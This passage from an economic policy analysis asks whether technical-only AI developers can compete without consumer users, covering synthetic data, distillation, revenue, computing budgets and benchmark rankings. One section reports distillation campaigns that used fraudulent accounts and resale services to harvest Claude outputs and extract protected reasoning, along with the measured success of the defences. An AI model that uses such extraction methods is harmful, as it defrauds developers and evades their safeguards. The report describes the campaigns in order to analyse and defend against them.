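But a simulated engineer can only make the kinds of request that the model behind it has learned to imitate. The imitation is likely to be good for common programming problems, which people discuss at length in public, and poor for a chipmaker's internal procedures. The Mercatus Center acknowledges that synthetic data inherit the faults of the real data they imitate, and that a model trained too heavily on them can get worse over time, a problem researchers call model collapse.

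A firm can use AI feedback without depending on a competitor if it trains its own judge model on its experts' decisions, or downloads an open model, which it can keep using indefinitely. If it pays to use Claude or GPT instead, it depends on a competitor's permission and prices. It may also gain some of that competitor's knowledge of people, part of which came from the kind of users a technical-only firm doesn't have.

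### Public and purchased conversations

Any firm can use public collections such as WildChat to see how people talk to an assistant. Jin and colleagues used WildChat to improve a small model's instruction following. A technical-only firm could use people's requests and discard ChatGPT's replies, or have its own model write new ones. If it trained on ChatGPT's replies, it would be distilling ChatGPT.

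The main problem for technical work is that shared conversations cover too little of it, which is why Jin and colleagues had to simulate the users in their reasoning experiment. Scientists have good reason not to share their most valuable exchanges, which often contain unpublished results. A fixed collection also becomes outdated as people start asking for things that earlier models couldn't do.

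Firms can buy more recent conversations, but the sellers are not always reputable. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries that offered access to Claude had kept copies of the exchanges and sold them. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, set up its own service, which resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges. The operators of such services often save conversations without their users' knowledge or consent.

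This trade shows that even companies with their own users will pay for real conversations. It is also evidence that a general assistant's developer doesn't have sole access to what people ask it. But a technical-only firm whose customers expect it to protect their designs would take a serious risk by buying other people's private chats.

### Distillation from rivals' assistants

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a company distils a rival's model without permission.

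In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later campaign by Alibaba was more than nine times as large. The table gives Anthropic's counts from September.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
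| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | Reasoning, and answers to give its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Reasoning, and answers to give its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, cybersecurity skills, and help with training data |
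| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | Better versions of its own users' sessions |

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI also reported a campaign that began in early July and aimed to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI blamed Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Three US security agencies also issued an advisory naming six companies, with activity by DeepSeek going back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

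Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations to Claude and kept Claude's responses for training. It suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its model partly to attract more developers' requests for this purpose. User data and distillation are therefore complements here, because a popular product provides realistic questions and a stronger model provides good answers. A technical-only firm would have to get its questions from experts or customers.

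The counts show how much these companies wanted Claude's outputs, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. But Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because it supports export controls on advanced chips and has argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress, which might suggest that the controls are failing, depends in significant part on copying American models.

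Distillation is becoming harder. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the company's defences, and O’Shei (2026) summarises the results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Copying the reasoning matters because models trained on it did better at coding and security tasks than models trained on summaries. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and companies that want the reasoning will look for methods the tests don't include.

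Developers can also keep their best models private, so a company that depends on copying can reach only the models its rivals release. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

Distillation has another drawback for a firm that stays technical-only for safety reasons, even if the rival permits it. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help people do dangerous things in biology or cybersecurity even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. Knowledge about people might carry over too, so a firm that asked Claude only about heat flow could not assume that its model had learned nothing about people.

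### Relying on a firm with a general assistant

PSI's proof shows how much a small company can achieve by openly using another firm's model. PSI developed the research system and ran it on its own infrastructure without needing a public audience, but Anthropic supplied the model. If Anthropic withdrew it, PSI would keep its software and its proof but would need another model for its next problem. OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor shows that a much larger company can also lose access.

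A firm can rely more safely on an open model, because the developer cannot take back a copy the firm has already downloaded. The firm still depends on that developer for the next version, and it may depend indirectly on other developers too. Cursor built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and coding was among the abilities that Moonshot sought from Claude in the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on any of those exchanges, part of Composer's skill comes from Claude.

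This reliance matters for a restriction meant to cover many developers. One technical-only firm can rent or copy what general assistants have learned, but if every developer were technical-only, there would be no general assistants to rent or copy. Developers would still have proof checkers, laboratories, hired experts and existing public conversations. Before citing PSI as proof that a technical-only firm can compete without users, a policymaker should therefore check whether other firms' users helped to train the model.

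### Requests that no check can settle

The hardest thing to replace is knowledge of what people want when they haven't said it. Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent to make a compound "more stable". The chemist may want it to survive heat, last longer on the shelf or resist breaking down in water. The firm can build a check for each property, and the agent could do perfectly on any of them, but it can't learn from these checks which property the chemist meant.

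One way to train for this is to give a simulated chemist a full specification and have the chemist leave part of it out of the first message. The agent may ask questions, and the firm scores the finished compound against the full specification, with a small penalty for each question. If the penalty is 0.05 and a correct compound scores 1, the agent should ask about water whenever doing so raises its chance of success by more than five percentage points. This should discourage both wild guesses and unnecessary questions.

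The hard part is deciding what the simulated chemist leaves out. Asking about water wastes real chemists' time if those who don't mention it nearly always mean heat, but not asking will often ruin the work if a third of them mean water. The firm needs to know how often each happens, which neither Lean nor a laboratory instrument can measure. It can use an AI model to make a guess from chemists' public writing, but published papers describe what chemists finally did, not what they first asked for.

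A technical-only firm can learn some of this from its own scientists and from customers who agree to share their requests. It may not need many people, since Jin and colleagues got large gains in instruction following from the conversations of 1,268 people. However, those people mostly asked about common topics. Two laboratories may use the same word differently, so a firm that has watched one work may still misunderstand the other.

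OpenAI and Anthropic don't necessarily know much more. Many of these requests come through engineers' business accounts, which the two firms don't train on by default. Moshkovitz's trouble with OpenAI's paper also suggests that a firm with a billion users can still present correct work in a form that the specialists who need it can barely use. OpenAI's model Astra helped her by piecing together the claims she wanted from different parts of the paper, but she had to know which claims to ask for.

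## Does revenue from users buy a lasting lead?

Revenue could give the developer of a general assistant a lead in engineering even if its models learn nothing about engineering from users' conversations. Customers pay subscriptions or usage fees, and the firm spends part of the money on chips to answer their requests. The rest can pay for staff, training runs, and the experiments that come before those runs. Investors cover any shortfall for as long as they are willing.

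OpenAI and Anthropic had very different results in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported on the filing Anthropic made before its planned sale of shares to the public. OpenAI's figures come from documents it sent to investors, which The Wall Street Journal obtained and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarised.

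| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.6 billion |
| Operating result with stock-based pay included | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Loss of $567 million |

The adjusted results leave out stock-based pay, and Anthropic's also leave out a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 in the second quarter, while Anthropic roughly broke even.

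### Who pays for the research

Revenue can fund research only after it has covered the cost of serving users. The table shows what was left as a percentage of each firm's spending on research computing, which includes experiments and training runs. At 100%, the remaining revenue could have paid for all the research computing, but not for staff or anything else.

| Firm and period | Revenue | Computing to serve users | Computing for research | Share of research computing that revenue could cover |
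|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | 63% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Under $3 billion | Most of $8.9 billion | Over 180% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | 11% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | 10% |

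The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from its leaked audited accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes the leak. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and users. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion, so investors also paid for most of its non-computing costs.

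Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports and those for the two Chinese developers from their share prospectuses. The Anthropic figures are the least reliable. They implied a loss of $5.2 billion before items such as depreciation, but the company later disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

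The figures for early 2026 come from Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it was spent on serving customers. Even if all the rest went to research, revenue covered it with billions of dollars left over. So within about a year, Anthropic went from relying on investors for more than half of its research computing to paying for all of it from sales.

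The firms also count revenue from cloud sales differently. When a business uses Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and pays for the chips. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such payments and didn't pay for the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Revenue figures for 2025 therefore make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it was.

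Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The money mainly gives Anthropic the credibility to sign enormous contracts. By November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

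MiniMax and Zhipu show that a developer can train large language models with very little revenue. Zhipu's expenses were more than eleven times its income. A technical-only firm could rely on investors' money too, but probably on a much smaller scale than the leaders. MiniMax's research computing cost about $190 million a year, less than a fortieth of OpenAI's. Investors also tend to give the most to firms that already have customers. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 alone (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), more than 500 times the size of Harmonic's $120 million round.

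### Users take chips away from research

Users bring in revenue, but serving them takes chips that could be used for research. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.19 million, a 46% lead for OpenAI. If each firm divided its chips in the same proportions as its computing spending that year, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 870,000 for research and Anthropic about 720,000, a lead of only about 20%. These estimates are rough, and the ranges for the two totals overlap, but they suggest that OpenAI used most of its extra chips to serve its much larger user base.

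OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026 to earn money from the eleven in twelve ChatGPT users who don't pay. By August, the advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue.

Growth can be expensive even when customers pay. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. Excluding the donation charge, expenses rose by $4.9 billion, nearly as much as revenue. The company mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long-term contracts.

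A technical-only firm avoids the cost of answering a billion people's everyday questions. To match OpenAI's research, it would need only as much computing as OpenAI uses for research. It may need even less, because OpenAI spent most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs. A firm that follows a few months behind can skip many of the failed experiments if it finds out which ones succeeded.

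### How much of the income is technical

The revenue a firm loses to a restriction depends on how much of its income comes from technical work. The closest figures in Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts are for sales to businesses. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts these at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of its revenue. If they were about half of the quarter's total, they accounted for roughly three quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth.

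But a business customer may be a law firm or a call centre. Anthropic's announcement of its February 2026 funding round gives a narrower figure, for its coding tool Claude Code, which was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion out of a total of $14 billion, or about 18%. Coding accounts for at least that much, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' software.

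*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that programming made up only 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, and that more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of conversations on Claude's own site and 44% of the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their software.

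These shares allow a rough estimate of how much revenue each firm would keep if it became technical-only. The estimate assumes that 44% of business spending at both firms is for technical work, and that the technical share of consumers' spending matches the technical share of their messages. Anthropic would keep 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 36%, or about 42%. OpenAI would keep 0.5 × 44% + 0.5 × 4.2%, or about 24%. At the third quarter's rates, that is about $7.2 billion a quarter for Anthropic and $2.4 billion for OpenAI.

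The true shares may well be higher. A coding agent that works for an hour uses far more computing than a request for a recipe, and businesses increasingly pay by usage. The estimate also leaves out most science and engineering other than software. But OpenAI's business customers may do less coding than Anthropic's, whose coding tools have dominated the corporate market.

Much of this technical income also depends on general models. Programmers who pay for Claude Code or Codex use models that can also write a wedding speech. If only products were restricted, a firm could keep selling such a model for technical work, but a ban on human models would put some of this income at risk.

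### How many years behind is a firm with less computing?

A firm with a smaller budget can reach the same capability later, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that training requires. Suppose the amount needed for a fixed capability falls k-fold each year. A rival trains a model today with m times as much computing power as a technical-only firm can afford. After t years, the technical-only firm needs only 1/kᵗ of what its rival used. It catches up with today's model when kᵗ = m, so

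t = ln m / ln k

If k is 3, a firm with a third of its rival's computing power is one year behind, and a firm with a tenth is about 2.1 years behind.

This assumes that the technical-only firm's computing power stays the same while it catches up. If both firms' computing power grows g-fold each year, the ratio m doesn't change but the smaller firm catches up sooner:

t = ln m / (ln k + ln g)

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

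Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes k about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months gives a range for k of 1.8 to 5.3. They measured how well models predict text, so k may be different for coding or chip design. The period they studied also ends before developers began using reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason.

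The table gives the delay in years, with 3 as a round figure near their central estimate.

| k | m = 3, computing constant | m = 10, computing constant | m = 3, computing grows fourfold a year | m = 10, computing grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 5.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The formula also converts lost revenue into a delay. If research computing falls in proportion to revenue and k is 3, becoming technical-only and giving up 58% of its revenue would delay Anthropic by about nine months. OpenAI's delay would be almost 16 months. If computing power still grew fourfold a year after the initial cut, the delays would be about four months for Anthropic and seven for OpenAI.

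A small newcomer would be much further behind. If it spent all of a $120 million funding round like Harmonic's on computing in one year, it would have about 1/67 of OpenAI's 2025 budget for research computing. With k at 3, it would be 3.8 years behind if its computing power stays constant, or 1.7 years behind if both firms' computing power grows fourfold a year. It could instead start from an open model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and spend its money on technical training alone. The delay would then depend much more on how good the open model is than on the newcomer's own computing power.

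The delay stays constant only while m does. Suppose the technical-only firm starts with a third of its rival's computing power, k is 3, and the rival quadruples its computing power every year while the technical-only firm doubles its own. The delay is then about seven months for today's best model and about two and a half years for the model the rival trains five years from now. It grows by nearly five months each year.

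The calculation also assumes that both firms benefit equally from better methods. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, k is lower for everyone else. Leaders may also find more methods because they can run more experiments, and this advantage would grow if AI systems took over much of the research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Revenue would then buy better methods as well as more chips, so the delay could grow instead of staying constant.

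### Economies of scale

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the standard economic argument that such advantages will concentrate the market. They found fierce competition among the leading developers of foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses, but thought the cost structure favoured a few very large firms. Training a leading model is a huge fixed cost, so the training cost per customer falls as a firm gains customers, which economists call an economy of scale. If training costs $5 billion, that is $500 per customer for a firm with 10 million customers and $50 for a firm with 100 million.

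General AI firms also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can serve programmers, lawyers and students. These matter most for a firm that sells only for technical work. If it needs an equally expensive model, its engineering customers have to cover the whole cost. A general firm can charge engineers less because other customers cover part of the cost.

Korinek and Vipra worried that the market might tip, meaning one firm gets so far ahead that others can't recover. They also worried about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production, such as chips and the models that run on them.

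Some developments since 2024 fit their argument. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that rapid growth in revenue and funding was allowing them to increase their share. In its illustration, if they started with 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years.

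But once the two firms use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production. Their lead over a technical-only firm would stop widening if that firm's computing power grew as fast as theirs. The chip shortage might hurt the smaller firm first, though. Chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and a firm with less money has more trouble reserving chips years ahead.

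*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic while investing in it, buying its models and competing with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first, and it is starting to equip its own data centres to reduce the risk. A firm that did only technical work would have much less bargaining power with the same suppliers.

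OpenAI has the most users, but it has not kept its lead in revenue. In 2025, its reported revenue was almost three times Anthropic's, but in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's was 1.7 times OpenAI's. The firms' different accounting rules may explain some of the change, but not most of it, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. That growth followed two years in which Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on computing. Anthropic's revenue came mainly from businesses, so the number of public users was a poor guide to which firms could pay for research.

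Anthropic's lead may be no safer. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter, while OpenAI's business sales doubled. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Such price pressure is a sign that customers have good alternatives.

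The cost of serving users also weakens the economies of scale. Copying conventional software for another customer costs almost nothing, but a language model uses computing power for every answer. OpenAI spent about as much on serving users in 2025 as on research computing, so its average cost per user can't fall nearly as far as the example of spreading a training bill across users suggests.

A firm that spends years of future revenue on chips is also taking a risk. According to Tully, Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its infrastructure contracts by value, or $441 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If they leave, the firm will have to use the chips for research that its income no longer supports, or rent them out. SpaceX already rents out to Anthropic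 and Google some of the data centre capacity it built for its own models, so the chips one developer buys to get ahead can end up training its rivals' models.

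## Have the firms with the most users pulled ahead?

The best-scoring public model in November 2026 came from Anthropic, which has a much smaller public audience than OpenAI, Google or Meta. If user data and revenue gave firms a strong compounding advantage, the developers with the most users would have the best models, and their lead would be growing.

The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A quarter of the index covers coding, a quarter covers science, and the rest covers office work, general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version in October and keeps the questions or answers private for 60% of the index, so developers can't easily train on them.

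| Developer | Latest user numbers | Main use | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 300,000 business customers (September 2025) | Coding and other business tasks | 65 (November) |
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion people a week on ChatGPT (December 2026) | Everyday questions, advice and writing | 62 (November) |
| Google | 1 billion people a month on the Gemini app (October 2026) | Everyday questions, alongside web search | 61 (November) |
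| Meta | 3.64 billion people a day on all its apps (third quarter of 2026) | Messaging and social media | 50 or lower (October) |
| xAI | About 600 million people a month on X and Grok (January 2026) | Social media | 50 or lower (October) |
| Moonshot | Over 36 million people a month on Kimi (October 2024) | General chat and coding | 46 (October) |

The three November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In October, the top five models were all from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the sixth was a Google model that scored 50, so no model from Meta or xAI can have scored higher than 50.

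*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's user count, and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives Meta's. The other counts come from the companies themselves. Some counts are of daily users and others of weekly or monthly users, and those for Anthropic and Moonshot are old, so only very large differences are informative.

### Meta, xAI and Anthropic

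Meta had billions of users long before ChatGPT. In May 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said a billion people a month were using the Meta AI assistant. Yet Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder, released 17 months later, as "our first frontier model", according to Veiga. Between those dates, Meta spent about $14 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to run its AI work. Meta's spending and hiring therefore explain its recent progress at least as well as its audience does.

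Meta's rank also depends on the choice of tests. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta's best model, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on an older version of the index, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the new version, it scored at least seven points below GPT-6 Astra, though it led one of the nine tests, which covers understanding documents.

Most of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users are talking to each other, and Meta can learn little from those conversations about the mistakes a language model makes. Far fewer use its newest assistant, Muse, a personal agent launched in August. Just over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts.

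xAI has a similar advantage in its access to the social network X, which it has owned since March 2025. But Grok 4.3 scored only 38 on the older index. Grok 4.5 then scored 56, and Grok 4.6 reached 61 about a month later, level with OpenAI's best model at the time, as Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) recounts. Access to X can't explain the sudden improvement, because xAI had it all along. The new ingredients in Grok 4.5 included Cursor's coding data, which came from a much smaller group of users doing technical work.

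Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the firm with the most users pulls ahead. It earns most of its revenue from businesses, whose data it doesn't train on by default. OpenAI also has many technical conversations. ChatGPT's consumers sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If 4.2% were about programming, they sent more than 100 million programming messages a day.

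In October, Anthropic's best model led in coding and OpenAI's in science. The figures below are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 46 | 42 | 28 or lower |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks carried out on a computer | 59 | 63 | 34 |
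| CritPt v2, hard questions | Research-level physics | 61 | 72 | 45 |

By mid-November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead in physics, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on the research tasks. On a separate index of coding agents, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 and Anthropic's two best models each scored 58, practically a tie. The main index has no separate mathematics test, and OpenAI and Anthropic both settled famous conjectures during the year, so it is unclear which company leads in mathematics.

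Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also ranked models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design and materials science. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If general use improved every ability together, OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant, would be unlikely to have such an uneven model.

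### Which came first, the users or the lead

OpenAI's longest lead began before ChatGPT had any users. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched ChatGPT that November. It used lessons from ChatGPT when fine-tuning GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, so early users may have made the model more helpful. But they can't have supplied the knowledge and reasoning it acquired in pretraining.

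The Chinese developer DeepSeek also built a strong model before it attracted a mass audience. It released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

More recent growth in users hasn't put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In August, OpenAI's best model was two points behind Anthropic's on the older version of the index. On the new version, it was one point behind in October and three points behind in November. These differences are small, and the two versions have different scales.

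User data can take months to reach a finished model, so some of the benefit from this growth may appear only in 2027.

### Anthropic before and after it trained on chats

Anthropic's 2025 change of terms allows a rough test of how much consumers' chats matter. Until August 2025, the company trained on these chats only if users sent feedback, gave explicit permission, or wrote something its safety systems flagged. It then asked all consumers whether it could train on their chats, with permission on by default, and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. The new terms applied only to chats that people started or resumed after accepting them.

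Claude was already competitive under the old terms. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, several months after OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users for ChatGPT. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 solved 72–73% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI's o3 solved 69% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 63%, according to Anthropic's own comparison. ChatGPT had at least 500 million weekly users by then.

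So a developer can evidently lead in programming without training on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic could still learn from its customers. It could train on the feedback they sent, and companies that built coding tools on Claude had a strong incentive to tell Anthropic where the model failed. Anthropic's own engineers used Claude too.

Anthropic rose to the top of the index after the change, which is consistent with the flywheel claim. But its revenue also grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which allowed it to train with far more computing power. To separate the effect of the chats from that of the extra computing power, Anthropic would have to train a second version of Claude without the chats and compare the two versions.

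### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download. The best ones come from developers with far fewer users than OpenAI or Google, so the gap between these models and the leading private ones is another test of whether user data and revenue help firms pull ahead.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a public proprietary model had scored at least as well on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale.

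| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The best open model was about as far behind in November 2026 as in July 2024, although ChatGPT's audience had grown roughly sixfold. Amazon's Ergo was much further behind. Amazon had an enormous customer base, but few of those customers were using its AI models.

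These lags are shortest on the day of release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the model hadn't changed. Raschka also compares only public models, so the true lag is longer if the leading firms had better unreleased models.

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones fell sharply and then levelled off. In 2024, Epoch found that open models had taken 5 to 22 months to match the best closed models on several tests. By late 2025, using a newer method that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an Epoch average of about four months in September 2026.

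Mozilla made its own estimate from data collected by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. At the closed models' rate of improvement, in which task length doubles every 5.5 months, that is a lag of

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

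Open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months, so they would catch up within a year if both trends continued. But Mozilla compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that was well behind the leading models by late 2026.

The gap is wider in some technical subjects. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch's general average. On the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi 34%, and the best model with already released weights 13%. But Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical work on a computer, which was higher than any other model. A technical-only firm that builds on open models should therefore look at results in its own subject.

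The choice of tests can also make the gap appear to close. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Once the leaders approach full marks, the others catch up on that test even if they are falling behind on harder work. When Artificial Analysis adopted harder tests in October, the difference between the best closed and open models rose from 3 points to 12.

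Open-weight developers also get some help from the leaders, including through distillation and published methods. A steady lag is consistent with the leaders gaining an advantage from their users and then losing part of it as others copy their models. A technical-only firm that can use the resulting open-weight models still benefits, as long as Moonshot and others keep releasing their weights.

### Developers without a public product

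A developer with no public product would provide a cleaner test, but such developers rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to build superintelligence without selling other products first. By November 2025 it had raised about $3 billion but had published no model or test score, so its funding showed investors' confidence in Sutskever rather than what the company could do.

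In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, Sutskever argued that Safe Superintelligence was less far behind in research than its budget suggested, because larger rivals use much of their computing power to answer customers and need engineers and salespeople for their products. The resources they have left for research are closer to what his company can afford. But OpenAI kept half of its computing power for research in 2025, and that half was far more than $3 billion could buy for long.

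Anthropic had a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. Before the release, it trained Claude on comparisons made by paid workers and on AI feedback, and the result was good enough to compete with ChatGPT. This shows that a firm could build a competitive model without a public product in 2022, when all firms had far less user data to learn from than they do now.

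### Other explanations for the rankings

Having many users is clearly not enough to put a developer in the lead, but their data may still help. Suppose user data add four points to OpenAI's score and nothing to Anthropic's. Without them, OpenAI would have scored 58 in November instead of 62, and Anthropic would still have scored 65 because of better algorithms, staff or computing power. The ranking would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether user data help.

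Copying hides the effect in another way. If OpenAI's rivals copy what its model has learned from users, all the firms' models improve and the gap between them hardly changes. That gap would then understate how much AI in general depends on users.

The table has only six developers, so one unusually good research team can change the whole pattern. All six are also successful firms. Including firms that attracted neither users nor much attention for their models might make the link between users and capability look stronger. But even a strong link wouldn't prove that users had improved the models, because better models attract users.

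The record is therefore evidence against a feedback loop strong enough to outweigh differences in talent, computing power and methods, but it can't rule out a weaker one.

### If models learn on the job

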